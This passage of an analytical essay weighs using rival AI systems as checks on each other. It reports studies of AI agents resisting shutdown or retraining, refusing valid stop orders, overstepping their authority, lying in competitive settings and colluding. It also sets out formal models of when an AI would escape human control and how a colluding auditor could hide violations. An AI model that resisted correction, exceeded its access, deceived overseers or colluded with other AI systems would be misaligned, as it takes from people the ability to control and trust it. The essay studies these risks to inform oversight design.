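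The advantage of such a narrow system is that people could set an alarm for thoughts it shouldn't have. A system designing molecular machines has no need to think about its programmers, other AIs or how to deceive anyone. If it starts to, something has gone badly wrong and people should end the project. This alarm can't work for AI systems that spy on each other, because their job requires thinking about minds, adversaries and deception. The same thoughts would show up in a system doing its work and in one planning to betray its owners.

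Yudkowsky expected both approaches to fail but thought the narrow system had better odds. His comparison also depends on two abilities people may not have: reading a system's reasoning well enough to notice when it turns to minds, and building a capable system that starts out knowing little about minds. Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of lies, plots and people guessing at each other's intentions. If a developer started with such a model, the warning sign would be present from the beginning.

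So the argument is weaker against using existing models as auditors than against a project that could choose between the two designs. It still counts against training those models further in adversarial reasoning, because much of what a system needs to know to detect subtle lies would also help it tell them.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must understand deceptive agents, but deny that it must become one. A person can study psychopaths without being one, and in their view an AI can do the same if it has the right training objective. They would train the system only to find the best explanation of its data, and could ask it to make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that it has nothing to gain from influencing events. If this works, the system could understand deception without having any motive to deceive. The 2025 paper presents this as a research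 plan, argued without equations, and much depends on whether a system trained to predict agents this well can avoid developing goals of its own. The plan also requires building one trustworthy kind of AI, which the Madisonian proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When someone orders the check to stand down

The objection assumes that an AI system with no ambition will give way too easily. Whether it will depends partly on what corrigibility includes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the original four-part definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

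A system that is corrigible in the full sense, which includes repairing safety measures and preserving human control, already has a motive to resist some encroachments. If a rival tried to disable the shutdown mechanism, the system would try to protect or restore it without wanting any power for itself. It would stand down only for the people responsible for it, but in practice it would have difficulty knowing whether an order came from them.

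*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found this problem while looking for something else. The researchers gave seven models jobs as administrators of a Linux computer and, while each model worked, sent it a security alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a verification code from the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, reasoning that they had arrived as ordinary user messages and that an attacker could have copied the code from the instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and in one case asked for a signed message, which the experiment could not provide. Grok 4 treated some of the alerts as attempts to make it break its safety rules.

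These refusals don't look like ambition. Azarm and colleagues counted them separately from power-seeking, which they estimated, after correction, at about 1% of tasks for Opus 4.6. So a model with almost no measured power-seeking still refused most valid orders to stop, apparently out of caution about impostors. This weakens the claim that unambitious systems simply stand down, but it doesn't help the Madisonian proposal much, because the refusals were also failures of human control.

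The models' suspicions had some basis, because a system that obeyed anyone who typed the right code would be useless as a check on a rival that had learned the code. Better authentication, such as cryptographic signatures that a rival can't forge, would help, but not if the rival stole the signing key or persuaded the person who holds it to send a genuine order.

### From resisting rivals to resisting people

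It remains to ask whether a system that wants power would resist people as well as rivals. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a simple model. A self-interested AI receives a reward *r* at each step while it keeps running. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, so a γ close to 1 describes a system that cares about the distant future. It can also pay a one-off cost *C* to escape human control for good, and the model assumes that an attempt always succeeds. The two policies are worth:

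- never escaping: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- escaping at once: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, staying under human control is worth about 50*r* and escaping is worth 99*r* − *C*, so the system escapes whenever *C* is less than about 49*r*. If γ is 0.9, staying is worth about 9.2*r* and escaping at most 9*r*, so the system stays even when *C* is zero. It would lose a step's reward by escaping, and it discounts future reward too heavily for avoiding shutdown to make up for that.

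Saklakov leaves systems with rivals to future work, but the formulas suggest that rivals have two opposite effects. They raise *C* if they help to defend people's control, which is the purpose of the design. They also raise *p* if they inform on each other and people shut down the accused systems. If *p* rises from 1% to 5% in the first example, staying is worth only about 17*r*, and the system would now give up as much as 82 steps' reward to escape. A check that makes shutdown more likely without making escape much harder gives a misaligned system more reason to escape. This matters less if people shut down only systems that have misbehaved, since a system can then avoid shutdown by behaving well, but false accusations remove that option.

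Thorstad explains a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen while the button is unpressed, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake, then under some fairly standard assumptions about rational choice it will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed. An ambitious system expects to have more power if it keeps running, so the theorem seems to apply to it.

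But Thorstad points out that an agent can have many goals, and that respect for people's preferences may be one of them. Staying in operation helps with most goals individually, but it may still be the wrong choice once the agent weighs them together, especially if it would lead to a catastrophe that frustrated its other goals. So ambition leads to resistance when it outweighs whatever else the system cares about. A developer who relies on that resistance has to know how strong each of the system's goals is, but the Madisonian proposal appealed to people who doubted that anyone could know this.

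In experiments, current systems sometimes resist being shut down or changed, and some models do so far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues ran 6,944 episodes with 15 models from six developers. They counted an agent as self-preserving if it tried to block, delay or undo a decision to switch off, replace, restrict or retrain it, whatever its reason. This happened in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those the person who had handed over the decision didn't get the outcome they needed. Agents often promised to take a step and never took it. The rate of self-preserving behavior was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

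The severity of the threat to the agent made the largest difference. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This complicates the case for rivalry. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommended that AI systems stand to lose a lot from a failed attack, so that they would not attack each other, but a system that faces a severe penalty also has more reason to resist the people who impose it. By contrast, the chance that someone would notice the agent's behaviour made no significant difference to how often the agent blocked the outcome.

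These figures don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues varied eight pressures towards self-preservation but kept at least seven high in every scenario. The simulated person also said nothing more after handing over the decision. The figures aren't all evidence of ambition, either. The agents gave their own fate as a reason in 37% of the self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

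### Paying informers with computing power

Brin's scheme is a good test of the objection because it specifies the reward. AI systems would earn memory and processor space, or access to other real-world resources, for "tattling" on their rivals. He also offers the right to reproduce to those that grow while behaving well.

Rewarding AI systems with computing power only works if they do more of whatever brings them more of it. Some systems may already do this, and if not, the scheme will favour those that come to, because they will collect more resources and produce more successors. They need not want power for its own sake. A system that wants to cure diseases and has learned that more processors help would behave in much the same way. Because nothing in the scheme sets a point at which a system has enough, it selects for open-ended ambition unless somebody adds a limit.

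A system in this position should also be reluctant to give its rewards back. Of the nine types of decision Zhang and colleagues tested, giving up access or computing resources produced the most self-preservation. Agents resisted in 69% of those episodes, and all 15 models did so at least sometimes. Accepting shutdown, which researchers have studied far more, ranked near the middle. The exact figure may not be reliable, since some types of decision had only two scenarios. Still, Brin would reward AI systems with what current agents seem most reluctant to give up, and would later need to take it back from any system that had grown too large. In Saklakov's model, doubling a system's reward at each step also doubles how much it would give up to escape control.

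Another difficulty is that a referee rewards the accusations it believes, whether or not they are true, so the systems learn whatever persuades it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In one of their two methods, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

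Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten cases. With the method that used the audience's thoughts, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and false or misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, though some were large in relative terms, such as the rise of nearly 190% in disinformation. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The improvement in persuasion also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

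The experiment shows that training a model to win an audience's approval can make it less honest even when nobody intends this. Brin's informers would also compete for a judge's approval, with much larger prizes. The experiment did not test whether the trained models would seek power.

Ying and colleagues tested six models in bidding contests across 50 business scenarios. Even when nothing in the instructions permitted lying, the bidders told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94% of single-round contests. In another version, the two bidders could question each other over several rounds, and each stood to gain by exposing the other's lies. This is close to what Brin has in mind, but falsehoods still appeared in 80 to 92% of contests. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because longer contests give bidders more chances to lie, but lying was clearly still common with a rival present.

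Ying and colleagues then let the models revise their strategies after competing. The models got better at lying. When the instructions allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56% after a single revision, and its bids contained more false claims.

No bidder lost anything by lying, however, because the auditor's findings never reached the client. Brin does ask for rules and referees, and a penalty could change the incentives. Suppose a successful accusation gains the accuser 10 units of computing power, and the referee believes 20% of false accusations. A false accusation then gains 2 units on average. The referee catches the other 80%, so it has to take away more than 2.5 units each time to outweigh that gain. If it believes half of the false accusations, the penalty has to exceed 10 units. A referee that is easier to fool therefore needs heavier penalties,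 and one judging disputes between systems much more capable than itself may be very easy to fool.

Even an accurate informer would benefit from its rivals' misconduct, because its rewards would stop if there were no faults to expose. So it may wait for a small problem to become a large one before reporting it. People could reduce some of these effects by offering rewards that don't accumulate, such as extra computing time that a system can use only for its next inspection. They could also reward a system's developer instead of the system. But each of these changes makes the informer more like an auditor doing a job and less like one of Madison's ambitious officeholders.

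### If AI systems will seek power anyway

Defenders of rivalry can answer that this is irrelevant, because powerful AI will seek power whatever its developers do. If so, people can only choose between one power-seeking system and several, and with several, each would at least face rivals.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if a system gains new options without any drawbacks, and its old options stay just as good, the best result it can expect can't get worse. So resources can be useful even for goals that have nothing to do with resources. But acquiring real resources takes time and effort, and other parties may respond to the attempt. The result leaves out these drawbacks, and when they are large enough, a system does better without the extra resources.

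Training for ability might also encourage the pursuit of influence as a side effect. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much an agent's actions affect the future states of its environment. In text games and in web and tool-using tasks, agents with more of this influence tended to perform better. This isn't surprising, since a competent agent must be able to change things. It also isn't evidence that the agents wanted more influence than their tasks required.

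Azarm and colleagues found little power-seeking when they gave seven models 2,800 tasks in which seizing extra access would have been useful but wasn't necessary. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate was between zero and about 5.6%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and Azarm and colleagues attributed much of its behaviour to confusion about which task it was supposed to be doing. Their test could detect power-seeking, since it flagged every run in which they told a model to seek power. However, models that needed 16 to 20 turns for a task showed power-seeking in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1% for those that finished within five. The longest tasks had only 25 turns, which is very short compared with the work that AI agents now do.

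The reply works only if power-seeking would reach a dangerous level whatever developers did, and if deliberately rewarding it would make little difference. The evidence doesn't support either claim. Zhang and colleagues found one of the highest rates of self-preservation in Claude Haiku 5.5 and one of the lowest in Claude Opus 5.5, though both come from the same developer. Something about how these systems are built evidently affects how strongly they try to preserve themselves. Even if some power-seeking is inevitable, that supports having several systems but gives little reason for rewarding them for wanting more power.

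The reply is stronger as a warning about the future. Thorstad grants that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that we can infer much from this about whether they would resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. That is fair, but we can't infer much about those circumstances from low rates of resistance during routine computer maintenance either.

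### Resisting machines but not people

Perhaps developers could train a system to resist other AIs and still obey people. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops something it has picked up when he asks. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but its preference can change once its owner has asked. A system could likewise prefer to keep fighting a rival and also prefer to stop if the right person tells it to. Thornley's theorem would not settle whether such a system would obey, because the system would care about more than what happens after someone presses the button.

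Some evidence suggests that one kind of resistance can be reduced without reducing another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with restriction, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving agents less freedom over how they worked roughly halved the task-related cases and did not change the others. However, these were changes to a scenario, and separating two dispositions in training may be harder. As El and Zou's models learned to win over audiences, they became less truthful, despite instructions to be truthful.

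Training would also have to produce a system that can tell people from machines that imitate them, and that stays obedient as it gets better at winning. Limiting its ambition to the powers of one office might help. But some cases would be difficult even if the training worked perfectly. Suppose a rival AI persuades a company's managers that their own system is malfunctioning, and they order it to stop blocking the rival. Obeying would let the rival defeat the check, but because the order really comes from the managers, refusing would mean resisting human correction. In this case, training could not teach the system to resist the rival without also resisting people, because the same refusal would do both.

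The best compromise may be a system that objects, alerts other people and then obeys. Some models already do something like this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, when Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed self-preservation, they mostly argued openly, and in most of those cases the person still got the outcome they needed. This check keeps people in control and makes it harder for a rival to win unnoticed. It fails if nobody with authority listens to the objection, or if the rival can win in the few minutes between the order and the second opinion.

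## Ambition tied to an office and ambition without limits

A system that objects to a bad order and then obeys it is close to what Madison wanted from an officeholder. The main answer to the power-seeking objection is to build this in from the start, by giving each AI system a drive to defend one office and no wider ambition. To stay role-bound, that drive needs four limits:

- Scope: the system defends the powers its office already has, and doesn't claim new ones because they would be useful.
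- Time: it cares about those powers only while it holds the office.
- Resources: it uses the money, computing power and access that come with the office. It may ask for more, but it doesn't help itself to more.
- Removal: it lets the people in charge of the office correct it, change its powers or replace it, and it doesn't try to control who comes next.

Open-ended ambition has none of these limits. A system that wants as much power as possible has good reason to do its job well while the job brings it influence, so the difference can go unnoticed for years. It shows only when defending the office and gaining power require different actions.

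### An auditor with a veto

Suppose a company uses one AI system to make its payments and buys an AI auditor from a different developer. The auditor can read the payment records and veto any transaction over $10 million, and it answers to a committee of the company's board.

| Event | Role-bound auditor | Open-ended auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment system gets around the veto | Blocks whatever still falls within its powers and reports the rest to the committee | Takes over the payment software so that nothing can get around it again |
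| The committee halves its budget | Says which transactions it can no longer check, asks for the money back, and works with what it has | Finds computing power elsewhere, or vetoes payments until the committee gives in |
| The committee replaces it | Hands over its records, passwords and open cases, then stops | Keeps the passwords, hides records its successor needs, or tries to discredit the successor |

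The right behaviour is harder to specify than the table suggests. If the payment system splits a $40 million payment into five payments of $8 million, the veto's literal wording covers none of them, even though its purpose applies to them all. An auditor that always follows the literal wording is easy to evade, but one that chooses whichever reading gives it more power is setting the limits of its own office. One compromise is to let the auditor hold suspicious payments for a day while the committee decides, and to release them automatically if the committee does nothing. The auditor could then interrupt a fraud without deciding how far its own powers extend, but anyone who can distract the committee for a day can get the payments through.

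It matters who cuts the auditor's budget. Suppose each check takes two hours of computing and the company makes 400 large payments a month. If the auditor's budget falls from 1,000 hours to 500, it can check only 250 payments, and it should tell the committee that 150 will go unchecked. But if the department that runs the payment system also controls the auditor's budget, it can stop the checks while leaving the auditor's veto formally in place. Madison thought that executives or judges who depended on the legislature for their pay would have a "merely nominal" independence in everything else. Someone outside the department must therefore control the budget, so that the auditor can accept cuts without giving the system it audits a way to disable it.

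The limit of time matters most when the committee replaces the auditor. In Saklakov's model, staying under human control was worth about 50 steps' reward to a patient system, and escaping was worth 99 minus the model's deduction for escaping. Those figures assume that the system collects the same reward after it escapes. An auditor that values its powers only while it lawfully holds them would get no reward after escaping, so it would only lose by doing so.

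Training might achieve this only partly, leaving an auditor that values unauthorised auditing at some fraction of the authorised kind. If escaping forfeits no reward, the auditor escapes when that fraction is above about 51%. If escaping forfeits 20 steps' reward, the threshold is about 71%. An imperfect limit could therefore be good enough in this model, though the developer would need a rough idea of the fraction. If the auditor refuses to leave, an enforcing authority has to remove it.

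### Whether human officials defend their offices

The proposal borrows its idea of an officeholder from Madison, but many constitutional scholars doubt that real officials behave as he expected. The best-known challenge, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that parties do much of the checking that people credit to branches. When Republicans in Congress resist a Democratic president, an example discussed in The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), they may be defending their party more than Congress. If so, the check weakens when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

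*Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law*, a law review article that partly defends Madison, sets out the sceptics' reasoning. Officials need parties to win elections and appointments, and they care about policy, money and their own careers. None of this gives them much reason to enlarge or protect their branch. Levinson calls the picture the sceptics reject "empire-building government".

Economists have worried about the opposite problem, officials who want too much for their offices. William Niskanen, who had worked in the US Defense Department and the federal budget office, assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. In his model, as Weimer (2013) explains in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, the bureau is the only supplier, and a passive legislature pays it one lump sum for its whole output. The bureau can therefore keep growing until the total value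 of its output just covers the total cost.

Suppose the auditor's first check each month is worth $10,000 to the company, and each further check is worth about $100 less because the auditor starts with the riskiest payments. Every check costs $6,000, so the company should buy about 40. But if the auditor can offer 80 checks or none, the company might as well accept, since 80 checks are worth about $480,000 in total and cost the same. The company is then no better off than it would be without an auditor, even though the auditor wastes no money on any single check.

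Niskanen was unhappy that this model usually predicted efficient bureaus that produced too much, and in 1975 he revised it. Civil service rules stop officials from pocketing what they save, so in the revised model they take the surplus in other forms, such as an easier job, and hide their true costs from whoever funds them. An auditor could get around the limit on resources in a similar way. If it needed two hours per check, it could tell the committee it needed three, and it would gain computing power without taking anything it hadn't been given. The limit is therefore only as effective as the committee's knowledge of how much computing power auditing needs, though a quote from a competing developer would help the committee judge this.

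According to Weimer, the evidence for Niskanen's model is mixed. Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* showed that budget-maximising officials don't necessarily produce too much once the legislature bargains with them. Officials may not be maximising budgets in the first place. Government Executive (2002) reported a study in which Dolan surveyed and interviewed senior federal executives in 1996 and 1997. The executives didn't favour more spending on their own agencies' programmes over other priorities. Career officials in the health department even wanted less spending on health care, child care and AIDS research than the public did. What officials tell a researcher may differ from what they ask for at budget time, but the findings still count against a theory in which every official tries to expand their agency.

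Some officials also seem to have defended an office without enlarging it. *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law* gives the example of Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, who resisted pressure from their own party's White House to authorise a surveillance programme they thought unlawful. Chief Justice John Roberts reportedly changed his vote to uphold President Obama's health care law, possibly because he worried about the Supreme Court's reputation. In both cases, loyalty to an institution seems to have meant using less power. The motives are hard to prove, and the article doesn't claim that such loyalty is common. Its most convincing example from Congress is a reorganisation in 1946.

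The same article gives a less comforting example. After the September 11 attacks, Congress, which was mostly controlled by the president's own party, would probably have authorised many of the Bush administration's policies, but the administration often claimed that the president already had the power under the Constitution. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to leave the presidency stronger than he had found it. He too was loyal to an office, and that kind of loyalty can push against the other branches without being selfish.

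The human record suggests that an AI's ambition could be tied to its office, but not that giving it an office would be enough to create that tie. According to the article, designers can encourage loyalty to an institution through its rules for entering and leaving and through its internal culture. An AI developer has much more control over both, since it can train many versions of a system and discard the ones it doesn't like. But it also has to watch for an equivalent of party loyalty. If the auditor and the payment system came from the same developer, or cared about the same outcome, that connection could outweigh their loyalty to their separate offices.

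### Where the limits could give way

An AI system could use its office to gain wider power. The auditor sees every large payment the company makes and can delay any of them, which could give it influence over suppliers, managers or other AI systems. It could do honest work until it had a chance to use that position. A developer could also create the problem by accident. If good auditors earn the right to audit larger companies, as Brin's scheme would reward well-behaved AI systems with growth, then each office is a step towards a bigger one. To keep an auditor bound to its role, the company should fill any larger post without treating it as a reward for the old auditor.

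Defending an office can also become a reason to expand it. Madison wrote that the means of defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". After the payment system has split one large payment into five, the auditor can reasonably ask for a veto over payments above $1 million. It can reasonably ask for managers' email when they start arranging deals there, and for control of the software that keeps the payment records when someone alters them. Each request answers a real threat, but together they leave the auditor running the company's finances.

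Courts offer a human parallel, because judges who can strike down other people's decisions can also decide, to some extent, how far that power goes. *Clarifying Judicial Aggrandizement* is about judges who enlarge their authority at the expense of Congress, the executive and the states by relying on "norms and ideas about the proper allocation of authority". They can do this while sincerely believing they are protecting the law.

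A rule that the auditor may request new powers but never grant them to itself would slow this down. It would help more if every new power expired after, say, six months unless the committee renewed it. Even then, the committee would rely on the auditor's description of the threats when deciding.

Training could fail in a way that has little to do with ambition. If the developer rewards the auditor for catching bad payments, the auditor could learn to follow the rules of its office or to prevent the company from losing money. These two goals lead to the same decision on almost every ordinary payment, but they conflict when the committee decides to replace the auditor with a cheaper and worse one. An auditor that follows the rules hands over its passwords, while one that wants to prevent losses has a reason to resist, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

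Current agents do cross limits to do a task better. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks with no attacker involved. Every task had a permitted route that was good enough and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email might search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve it. The limits covered data, tools, the scope of the request and how long the agent should carry on, so they correspond roughly to three of the limits on an officeholder. The tasks didn't test whether an agent would accept removal.

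The models that were best at the tasks crossed these limits in 43 to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs, but did so within its authority in only 40%. Llama 4 Maverick almost never crossed the limits, mostly because it rarely made much progress, and it completed the task in only 27% of its runs. Taking too much data was the most common violation. It usually wasn't necessary, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one model completed the task at least once without crossing any limit.

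These rates are much higher than the 0 to 5.6% that Azarm and colleagues found when they looked for power-seeking among AI system administrators, but the experiments measured different things. Cao and colleagues deliberately put details into the tool results that made the shortcut feel like a natural next step, and they counted an unauthorised look at a customer record as a violation. Some of the limits were also unwritten professional norms, and people who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. So the figures don't show how often agents overstep in normal work, and they aren't evidence of a desire for power. They do suggest that a system can break a scope limit by doing its assigned job too thoroughly, as when an auditor reads private emails to check payments more carefully.

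### Services with nothing to defend

Drexler would avoid much of this by not creating officeholders. He argues that people wrongly picture advanced AI as beings with their own interests, when they could use the same intelligence as services. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects), he divides a large project into four kinds of work. Generative models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

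In this arrangement, an audit is a task with an end. The auditor receives the records of one payment, has two hours of computing to examine them, returns a judgement with reasons, and keeps no memory of the case. It has no term of office to extend, and it can be replaced by sending the next payment to a different model. Drexler thinks correction isn't a special problem here, because any sensible plan includes ways to revise it. That is right about plans, but it helps correct a system only if the system has no goal that outlasts its task.

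Bounded services can still provide a check because the check comes from how people arrange the work. The company can set up its bank so that no large payment goes out without a signed approval from the auditor. Then the auditor doesn't have to fight for its veto, because a payment that bypasses it simply fails. (Drexler adds conditions intended to stop the services from colluding, such as giving them different information and limiting how they communicate.)

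The limits make the auditor less useful, though. An auditor that forgets each case will never notice that five payments of $8 million belong together. It would catch more fraud if the company gave it a month of records at a time or let it keep a file on each supplier. But either change would also give it a longer task and a wider view of the company, making it more like a permanent officeholder. Someone has to decide how much fraud to tolerate to keep the auditor's job narrow.

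Competitive pressure is likely to push that decision towards wider tasks. A reply to *Gaming the Future* on the blog Bayesian Investor considers Drexler's approach more promising than checks and balances between AI systems, which it expects to leave people in a precarious position at best. Many AI systems with limited and different goals might keep working as tools, and this fits current trends well enough that it might not need drastic enforcement. But the post calls it "reckless" to assume this will happen by default. It compares Drexler's precautions to computer security, which a typical developer can afford but won't pay for without pressure. It gives his ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

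Drexler also accepts that well-behaved services aren't enough, because someone incompetent or malicious could still build something dangerous. He wants people to use advanced AI to prepare strong defences against that. The services leave a gap if they are also supposed to replace Madisonian rivals, because an auditor that examines one payment at a time won't notice that another company has built an open-ended system unless someone gives it the task of looking for one.

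### AI systems in assigned roles

An AI officeholder may do too little as well as too much. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in roles whose duties come from real institutions. In one setting, based on a scientific conference, an "area chair" read a paper and its reviews and recommended whether to accept it. A "program chair" then read the same material and made the final decision. In the hard cases, three vague reviews argued against the decision that the real conference had made, and one detailed review argued for it.

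When the instructions gave only a title and a task, the program chairs sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. Xie and colleagues then added a list of duties, which told the program chair to decide independently and to overrule an area chair who had merely counted votes, and the figure fell to 28%. Some of the remaining cases were probably honest disagreement with the conference, because models that saw only the paper often disagreed with it too. Without the list, the program chairs followed the majority 17 percentage points more often than their reading of the paper alone would explain, an excess that disappeared once the list was added. But they also became somewhat less willing to follow a majority that had argued its case well, and agreement fell from 99% to 91%.

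This is fairly encouraging for writing down an AI system's duties, but less so for using the program chair as a check on the area chair. In the hard cases, the program chair agreed with the area chair's recommendation 933 times out of 944. With explicit permission to overrule it, the program chair still agreed 891 times out of 939, and a single model accounted for more than half of the disagreements. Agreement isn't a failure when the recommendation is sound, but in nearly half of the cases without the list of duties, the final decision followed the vague majority, which is the timid use of a veto that Madison worried about.

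The models did much better when they could check a claim against a record. When researchers planted a false procedural fact in a lawyer's argument, models acting as judges in real US Supreme Court cases repeated it in only 2.9% of rulings. So a payment auditor should probably do well at comparing an invoice with a contract, and less well at deciding whether a confident manager has a good reason for an unusual payment. Its reports may also need checking. When the models acted as chairs of parliamentary committees, 20 to 65% of their citations of a witness's claim, depending on the model, left out both limitations that the witness had attached to it.

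AgentCity, a 2026 design for AI agents that belong to different owners, depends less on a sense of duty. It separates power into three branches. The agents propose and vote on rules for their shared work. Software carries out the rules as smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. People settle disputes, and they can freeze an agent or fine its owner. The agents can't change the founding rules or the procedure for making new ones. If the software works as intended, an agent can't use a function outside its authority, whatever its goals.

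This makes the limit on scope much stronger for anything that has to pass through the software. It doesn't stop an agent from persuading a person to act for it, or from acting outside the software. The design also relies on four "clerk" agents being trustworthy. They register members, run debates, check proposals and turn approved rules into code, so a clerk with open-ended ambition would be well placed to gain power. If the human judges fail while most of the agents are hostile, AgentCity has no defence left.

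AgentCity's designers planned to test it with 200 agents over 200 rounds. About 15% of the agents would be adversarial from the start, and the designers would add 15 more adversarial agents halfway through, including five that would vote as a bloc. They registered 25 predictions. When they published the design, they had run only a pilot with five agents and simulated contracts, and the main experiments were still under way.

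## Whether rival AI systems would watch each other or collude

An AI auditor that stays within its authority still protects nobody if it and the system it audits agree not to report each other. This could be worse than having no auditor, because the people relying on it would stop checking the system themselves. From outside, the two systems' silence would look the same as if they had nothing to report.

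### From noticing a violation to stopping it

Suppose that, in the company whose payment system and auditor come from different developers, the payment system starts sending small sums to an account it controls. The auditor has to see those payments, recognise them as theft and decide to report them. The report then has to reach someone who can freeze the account, and that person has to understand it, believe it and act before the money is gone.

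A check like this is less reliable than any of its parts. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole check works 59% of the time.

Collusion most obviously affects the decision to report, but it can spoil the other steps too, and the auditor would not have to lie. It could agree not to examine certain accounts, so that it never sees a violation. It could also mention the theft on page 240 of a long report, or send a clear warning a day too late.

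The committee might put all of this down to carelessness. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, makes a similar point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Today's agents make so many odd mistakes that an investigator who caught one in an error wouldn't suspect a conspiracy. (Two systems can also miss the same violation because they share a flaw, without any agreement between them. That is a separate problem.)

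### When silence pays

Suppose the payment system gives the auditor one unit of extra computing power for every month it keeps quiet, and the auditor values each month 10% less than the one before. Permanent silence is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units to the auditor, so the committee has to offer more than 10 units for a report. A more patient auditor that discounts each month by only 1% would value silence at 100 units.

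But the auditor also has to worry that the payment system will report it first. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening each month and would cost the auditor 5 units. The value of silence, *V*, is then given by

*V* = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9*V*) − 0.1 × 5,

which comes to about 2.1 units. Even the patient auditor's silence is now worth only about 3.7 units. A small chance of betrayal makes collusion much less attractive, which is why competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses.

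If the two systems are hiding an attempt to escape human control, though, they may stand to gain much more. A 10% chance of something worth 1,000 units has an expected value of 100 units, and people may have nothing comparable to offer.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts some of the tools people use against cartels. One is a bounty for an AI agent that flags suspicious behaviour by another agent in the same market. Another is a "shadow" agent that watches the others without competing with them and is rewarded only for detecting collusion. The shadow agent is probably the better choice, because it doesn't gain market share when another agent gets into trouble. Neither agent has to be certain, because statistical signs of collusion can, in principle, be enough to make the others think they might get caught.

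Monitoring can deter collusion only if AI agents respond to the risk of detection. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a simple version of this by warning agents making market decisions that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. The warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally. One agent, whose prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, colluded significantly more after being warned that its thoughts would be monitored, though its written reasoning looked no more collusive.

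This result suggests that people can't rely on telling AI systems that someone is watching, or on reading their reasoning to see whether they took in the warning. It doesn't show that deterrence fails, because a warning is weaker than a penalty.

### Agreements that people can't join

If distrust is what breaks up cartels, AI systems would be better able to collude if they could trust each other more than human conspirators do. Yudkowsky expects that they could, and he addresses this in points 34 and 35 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Point 34 is that people couldn't take part in the agreements superintelligences would make, so even many systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Point 35 is that systems able to reason about each other's code could behave like a single agent, even while people thought they were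 playing the systems off against each other.

Reading each other's code could help the systems collude because each could check what the other will do instead of guessing. Suppose the auditor and the payment system both follow the rule "stay silent if the other's code commits it to silence, and otherwise report it". Neither can secretly plan a betrayal, because the other would see the plan in its code and report it. In the example above, the chance of betrayal falls from 10% to zero, and silence is worth 10 units again.

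This kind of collusion faces serious obstacles. A modern AI model is mostly a huge collection of numbers, and even the people who trained it can't tell from these numbers what it will do. A system that receives a copy of its rival's code also has to know that the rival is really running it. Developers guard their models closely, so two rivals would probably have to break the rules to inspect each other. Much more capable systems might overcome these obstacles, but the first rivals probably couldn't collude this way.

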